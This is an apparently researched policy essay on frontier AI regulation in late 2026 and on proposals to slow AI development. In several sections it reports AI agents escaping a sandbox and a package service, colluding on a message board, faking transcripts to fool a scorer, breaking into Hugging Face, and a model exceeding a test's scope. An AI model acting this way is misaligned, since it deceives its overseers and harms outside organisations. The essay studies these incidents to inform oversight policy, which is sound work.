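### Who would tell the state?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California would have to rely on press reports, whistle-blowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. The law does forbid companies to punish some whistle-blowers for telling the authorities about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would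 have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the package service that OpenAI's agents escaped through might not, even though that engineer could be the first to see something wrong. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistle-blower law, which mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken a law, so it is less useful to someone who has seen something dangerous but legal.

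In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later, better laws. Casper and colleagues argue for process rules on the same grounds. If the law's purpose is to produce evidence, a missing report matters more than a low penalty. Ziosi and colleagues support the law's approach but say California still needs to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027 at the earliest, so it is too soon to tell how much the law has revealed.

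### What California has added since

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that can independently check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, which according to Xinhua need not exist until January 2029. A software trade group opposed both laws because they would create a separate Californian auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had already asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the attack on Hugging Face.

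The new laws make outside checks easier to organise but don't require frontier developers to allow them. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued nine days after he signed the laws, asked officials whether the state should require developers to do so. It also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models and about adding a range of loss-of-control events to the incidents companies must report.

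In November, state officials recommended that California set its own baseline standards and require independent testing during training as well as at release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also want the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. These powers would go well beyond anything in SB 53. But these are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

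### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. She thought the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

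New York's amended RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. It puts the heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how a company develops its models, so the law, like California's, applies to some of what happens before release. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

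New York's law is stricter than California's in two ways. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written news analysis in The Machine Herald. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This office could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature, but only within the law's definitions.

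### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has the broadest reach and the largest penalties of these laws. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

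A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, explains how to meet the duties. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and must show in another way that it meets the duties. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The Code covers loss of control in more detail than either American law. It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed and the autonomous improvement of AI systems. Signatories also have to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems, as OpenAI's agents did on a message board a year later. Before release, a signatory has to decide what level of each risk it will accept, a choice California also leaves to the company. It then has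 to explain why the model falls within those levels and send the Commission a report.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report after a serious incident. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it and require a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

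In July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, amendments that postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as medical devices. They did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review explains. They also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

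The AI Office may not have enough people to do this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can make little use of its power to test models if it has no staff who can run an agent for a week and understand what it did.

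The EU AI Act covers companies' internal work only to a limited extent. If a company intends to offer a model in Europe, its duties begin during training. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it generally doesn't cover a model that never goes on the market. A company could therefore keep its most capable model for its own research and have almost no obligations under the Act for that model.

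### How the United States came to test models before release

The United States has no federal law like these. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't create a licensing system. Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute, and expected courts to block any attempt.

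However, the government did have a statute it could use to impose export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June it applied them to Anthropic, in what Brennan Center (2026) describes as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July.

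Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. Lee concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the action against Anthropic had not been a special case.

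The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Information* reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that companies had begun adopting a separate "self-regulatory" safety framework that Trump had laid out.

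### Is this licensing?

Critics with very different politics say the American system is licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours fast technological progress, argued that the order had set up an approval process that was voluntary in name only. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion.

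They are right about the pressure on companies. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government. The government doesn't need to threaten anyone openly, and a company that complies with a request has no formal decision to challenge in court. That may be why judges have had little to rule on, though Just Security expected them to stop a licensing system.

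Under an ordinary licensing system, companies know what they have to prove, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. An aircraft manufacturer can read the rules before it designs a plane. AI companies face some of the burdens of a licence without these protections. The public can't tell whether the government tests for loss of control or only for hacking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and "post-hoc", while agreeing that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. At the time, the government was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, which makes it harder to know how much the action had to do with safety.

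The American system is a stronger precaution than California's law in one respect, because it has kept models off the market. It is much less useful against rogue deployments. Withdrawing Claude Fable 5 from the public did not stop Anthropic from running it on its own computers, and no public information suggests that the framework covers models a company never plans to release.

### What the public assessors can do

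The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the British government's technology department. Its staff test leading models, often before release, and publish research on testing methods. They have found serious problems, such as Claude Mythos 5 going beyond the scope of a test and affecting real organisations. But the institute isn't a regulator. It needs companies' agreement to access unreleased models, and it can't fine a company or delay a release over what it finds.

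Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In 2024 it signed testing agreements, also voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies have more reason to cooperate with it than with the British institute because it is part of the Department of Commerce, which also enforces export controls, but the centre itself has no power to block a model.

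Voluntary access lets a company offer only the models it is comfortable showing, so the institutes may know a great deal about a model that is about to go on sale and nothing about a research model at the same company. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal think tank LawAI said that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into internal use.

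The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must review existing research every year and tell governments what it shows about AI's benefits and risks, without prescribing policies. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, in February 2026. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel can't say much about a nuclear crisis that AI makes worse, which is one of the more plausible routes to an existential catastrophe.

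The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, in time for the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The report brought together published evidence, which is useful to governments without experts of their own. But the panel doesn't test models and can't demand a company's records, so its September brief on the Hugging Face attack had to rely on what others disclosed.

### Which duties applied to the Hugging Face attack?

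The attack is a good test of these rules because it began in an internal evaluation, harmed another company and killed nobody. Also, most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Duties before the test | Duty to report the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Follow a published framework that covers internal use; send the state risk summaries | Doubtful |
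| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force, but no enforcement until August | Few or none for the internal model | Possibly, for GPT-5.6 Sol's part |
| US federal framework | Unfinished | None known | None known |

The attack doesn't fit the categories in SB 53 that require death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their transcripts, and the exception for deliberate tests may not apply because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer, not to escape OpenAI's control, and that crude fakes do not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law would also apply only if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many it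 took.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Newsom's request to add incidents like the recent ones also suggests his office did not think the existing definition clearly covered them.

In Europe, the internal model was probably exempt because it was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so OpenAI might have had to send the Commission a report if it already offered that model in the EU. Even then, the AI Office could not have fined OpenAI for missing the Code's five-day deadline in July, because the office's powers began on 2 August.

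A wider definition of an incident would have helped little without a shorter deadline. If the law had required OpenAI to report the 27 June alert about the agents' message board, California's 15-day rule would have made the report due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 2 July and a 72-hour deadline on 30 June, more than a week before the attack began. An official would still have had to understand the report and act on it, as OpenAI's own staff failed to do with the alert.

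Ordinary law did apply. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November under a general law against unfair and unlawful business practices. California alleges that OpenAI failed to stop its agents and deceived the public about the attack. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and heavily edited messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

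The lawsuit partly supports Tucker and colleagues' view that existing liability law can deal with corporate negligence. But California began its investigation in September, two months after the break-in, and it knew what to investigate because Hugging Face had detected the break-in and announced it. If the agents had attacked a company with worse security, or only OpenAI's own network, the state might never have learned of the attack.

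### What remains voluntary

Companies still decide how much risk to accept, in the frameworks California requires and under the European Code. They also decide whether to let METR or a government institute examine an internal model.

Pausing is voluntary too, except where a government blocks a release. A company that found signs of a rogue deployment in December 2026 would have to follow its own framework, and in California it might have to file a report. It would not have to stop training, switch off the affected model or warn other companies that its agents might attack them.

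## Should frontier AI development be slowed, and who could do it?

An AI company can pause its own work temporarily, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but it will not stay paused for long if its rivals carry on. The US government is in the best position to slow all the leading American companies at once, though China would probably have to take part in any slowdown lasting more than several months. There is a good case for a moderate slowdown if researchers use the extra time to make AI safer, but neither government has agreed to one so far.

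### Pause, slower pace, conditional stop or ban

Suppose a company trains a more capable model every three months. Under a six-month pause, it would train none for six months and then return to its earlier pace. If it slowed to half its present pace, it would train one every six months. A conditional stop would delay the next model until the company met a stated requirement, such as showing that its monitors reliably detect agents trying to break out of a test. Meeting the requirement might take a week or ten years. A ban would prohibit models above a certain level of capability until governments lifted it.

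The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No company paused, according to Lawfare because none could be confident that the others would do the same.

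In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories, who included Hinton and Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. They did not specify how a law should define superintelligence or who should enforce the ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, check how they are used and restrict research that could make AI more dangerous. People could keep using existing AI applications that are safe. A version from November 2025 forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Meta used nearly 40 times as many to train Llama 3.1 in 2024.

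MIRI wants such a strict ban because it considers the danger so great. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that if researchers built superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome would be human extinction. Someone who believes this should accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it. But the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of only a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and for anyone who agrees with them, the dangers of enforcing a ban matter much more.

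In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and stressed that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, was closer to a conditional stop. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

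Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and suggest perplexity as a measure. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't.

### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

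Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have made good use of the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or hacking, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little about more capable models. Today's models misbehave, so researchers can study the causes and test remedies. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

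This is a good argument about laboratory research, because the experiments OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack required models that could carry out attacks. It is weaker for laws and institutions, because setting up a register of AI chips and training government inspectors take years and don't require a misbehaving agent. A six-month slowdown in 2023 would not have added much time for that work, but a longer one could have.

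Amodei's reasoning also implies that models become worth studying at about the same time as they become dangerous, so anyone who waits for models worth studying before slowing down will start late.

How much companies would have to slow down depends on how close the critical level is. If they would reach it in 12 months at their present pace, halving that pace would add one year, and cutting it to a third would add two. By METR's estimate, halving the pace would only return Anthropic to its speed in 2024 and most of 2025, which hardly anyone considered slow at the time.

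### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access that its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Any agreement to slow down would depend on this access, because each company would need some way to know that the others were complying.

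Evaluators' access during training matters because OpenAI's agents began misusing the company's package service two months before they attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator who arrived just before a product release would have missed this, but one working alongside the staff in May might have asked why agents were leaving notes for one another.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, and METR began receiving such access in October. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is an example of what outsiders can learn inside a company, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it.

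Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law requiring leading developers, including Anthropic's rivals, to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and publish regular risk reports. The law would override state laws on the safety matters it covered, so depending on its wording, it could block stronger rules that California is considering, such as a power to order an emergency shutdown.

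Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR can't order Anthropic to change anything and needs the company's consent to be there. Even legal powers help only if officials use them. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

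### Could the companies agree among themselves?

The next step in Amodei's plan is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Many employees of leading AI companies want something similar. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

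In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In October, Altman presented three ideas that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. After OpenAI published its November proposal, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected to relying on perplexity. By early December, the companies had exchanged proposals but not announced a joint limit.

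AI companies have also acted alone. OpenAI said publicly that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic later paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions show that a company can sometimes pause despite competition. But the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes how a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and how others then loosen their safety commitments to keep up, which speeds up the race further.

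Whether companies could break out of this cycle depends on what each would prefer if it could trust the others. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome would be for one of them.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

This company would rather slow down together than win the race, but being left behind is its worst outcome. If p is the chance that its rival slows down, the company does better by slowing down when

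10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which is true when p is more than two-thirds. Now suppose there are four rivals, and that one cheat is enough to restart the race. If each is independently 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all four do so is about 66%, which is slightly too low. All five companies could sincerely want to slow down and still race. Better verification might be enough to change their minds.

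If winning the race were worth 12 to the company instead of 8, it would cheat even if it were certain its rival would slow down. An agreement would then need penalties too. A penalty of 10 would deter the company from cheating on a rival that kept its word if the chance of getting caught was above 20%. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. If they mean it, the first set of values is closer to OpenAI's, and OpenAI mainly needs a reason to trust its rivals. But outsiders can't easily tell whether they mean it, and the other companies may have different preferences.

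### Competition law

Companies that agreed to slow down might also break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement. Lawfare warns that a pause might violate antitrust law even if its designers dealt well with the other problems.

If AI companies agreed to slow development, a safety motive may not protect them under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members should not compete on price because cheap work would endanger the public. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such arguments. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled the case.

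The obvious way around competition law is for a government to set the limit itself. Companies can generally lobby together for such a limit without breaking competition rules, and Congress could exempt particular safety agreements. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private deal, but a much smaller one if the US government wants a slowdown.

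### What Washington and Beijing have said

In the third step, global coordination, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. US President Donald Trump has been an obstacle to this. Before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

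Xi sounded more cautious and said that AI must always remain under human control. That statement commits China to very little, because almost everyone agrees with it and it sets no limit on what Chinese companies may build.

The U.S. and China did agree to keep talking. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held their first dialogue on AI. After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

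The incident channel could prevent a disaster without slowing AI. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, American officials could use the channel to explain that it wasn't a deliberate attack. For that to work, the company would have to find out quickly what its agents had done and promptly tell its own government, but in July OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents had done.

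Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation. This addresses one of the more plausible ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. But Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it will work. The agreement also does not cover what AI companies do in their own laboratories.

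Bessent also wants American companies to stay ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling their lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres.

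Bessent is right that Chinese companies would gain ground if only American ones slowed down. But a lead over China doesn't protect Americans from American AI agents, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A lead also makes it safer to slow down, because a country six months ahead can spend some of that time on safety without falling behind. Chip restrictions may preserve the lead, but they also give China reason to suspect that any American proposal for limits is meant to hold it back. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

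### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

Anthropic, as quoted in Lawfare, says a pause would be credible only if several well-resourced companies in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and each verified that the others had stopped. The companies would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to check. They need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could track the chips and look for unexplained power use. MIRI's proposed treaty is based on this kind of monitoring. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so MIRI would restrict research into those methods too. To enforce that, inspectors would have to find out what researchers are working on, and companies and governments treat that information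 as secret.

Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors monitored a factory in Utah. The arrangement lasted until 2001. But those inspectors were looking for missiles that travelled by rail, while someone could carry a copy of an AI model out of a building on a few hard drives.

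Open-weight models limit how long a partial slowdown could be useful. In early December the best one, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If closed-model companies stopped while open-weight developers kept their present pace, the gap would disappear in three months. If the closed-model companies went at half speed, the gap would take six months to close. In hacking, where the gap was six to seven months, closing it would take 12 to 14 months at half speed.

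These estimates may be too pessimistic. Open-weight developers probably owe some of their progress to copying the leaders, so they might slow down if the leaders did. The leaders' internal models are also further ahead than their public ones. But the one- to two-year slowdown Amodei wants would almost certainly have to include Chinese developers and open-weight models. Even then, it could not remove the models people have already downloaded.

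### Would a slowdown entrench the leading companies?

Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, has complained about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" (quoted in Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A private agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would deserve this criticism. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

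How much a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its design. Under a limit on AI ability, like the one OpenAI proposes, weaker companies could catch up until they also reached it. If every company had to improve at half its present speed, the leaders would stay in front. Expensive paperwork would also favour large companies, but lawmakers can exempt small ones, as California and New York have done by applying their strictest duties only to developers with high revenue.

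Some critics distrust the companies asking for limits. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They call it "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that benefit itself.

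*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

Critics are right that Anthropic warns about frontier AI while racing to build it. Amodei argues that authoritarian powers might control the technology if Anthropic didn't build it, and that a careful company can push others to compete on safety. Every company can tell itself something similar, so the argument can't justify the race as a whole. It is also hard to test, because nobody knows how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without Anthropic.

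Other parts of the statement are less fair. The signatories write that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, but the company published its new policy and its reasons for dropping the promise to pause. It also gave METR access before its rivals did, which is evidence that it will make some sacrifices for safety. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, spread the blame more evenly, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

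The signatories don't agree on what to do instead. They include Nate Soares of MIRI and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, who want development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The statement therefore shows that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they support a slowdown.

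### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, would rather make society better at withstanding and recovering from harm than restrict AI models. They think governments will struggle to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and that trying would leave a few powerful companies guarding those abilities. In their view, everyone would then be exposed at once if one of those companies failed to keep them secure.

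They would put most defences where an attack would do its damage. A language model can't determine whether a polite email asking someone to open a file is honest or fraudulent, but an email provider can check who sent the email and whether the file is dangerous. Governments could also require companies to report incidents, protect whistle-blowers, hire more technical experts and help defenders adopt AI. Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

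Resilience works best against cyberattacks. Good security practice still stops most AI-assisted attacks, and a hospital with working backups can recover from many of the rest. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, which is a reason not to slow every use of AI equally.

Slowing frontier AI development helps against a pandemic caused by a known pathogen because it gives governments time to prepare. They can stockpile masks and vaccines, improve ventilation, and get companies that sell custom DNA to check who is buying dangerous sequences. These precautions would be less useful against a new pathogen, because nobody could stockpile a vaccine for it in advance.

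Resilience also directly addresses the threat of slow erosion. In the earlier formula for accumulating damage, doubling the rate at which society repairs its institutions halves the eventual damage, even if AI does just as much harm each year. But courts, newspapers and parliaments do much of the repairing, and AI might weaken them.

Resilience is least convincing as a defense against AI agents escaping from the company that built them. Better hospital security makes it harder for them to do harm, but doesn't stop them from copying themselves or hiding a flaw in the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor would also rely on monitors and narrow permissions inside the company, but if more capable agents learned to evade these controls, people would need to find and remove those agents before improving the controls.

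Any policy built around recovery is also limited, because people can't recover from an existential catastrophe. Resilience can prevent one by stopping a smaller disaster from getting worse, for example by keeping food and power supplies working after a cyberattack so that governments don't collapse. But learning by trial and error would still be unsafe with a system that might permanently take control on its first serious attempt.

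A software company can repair a flaw in days, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment, and AI models improve every few months. Slowing the development of the most dangerous abilities would give hospitals more time to replace that equipment, provided that somebody pays for the replacements.
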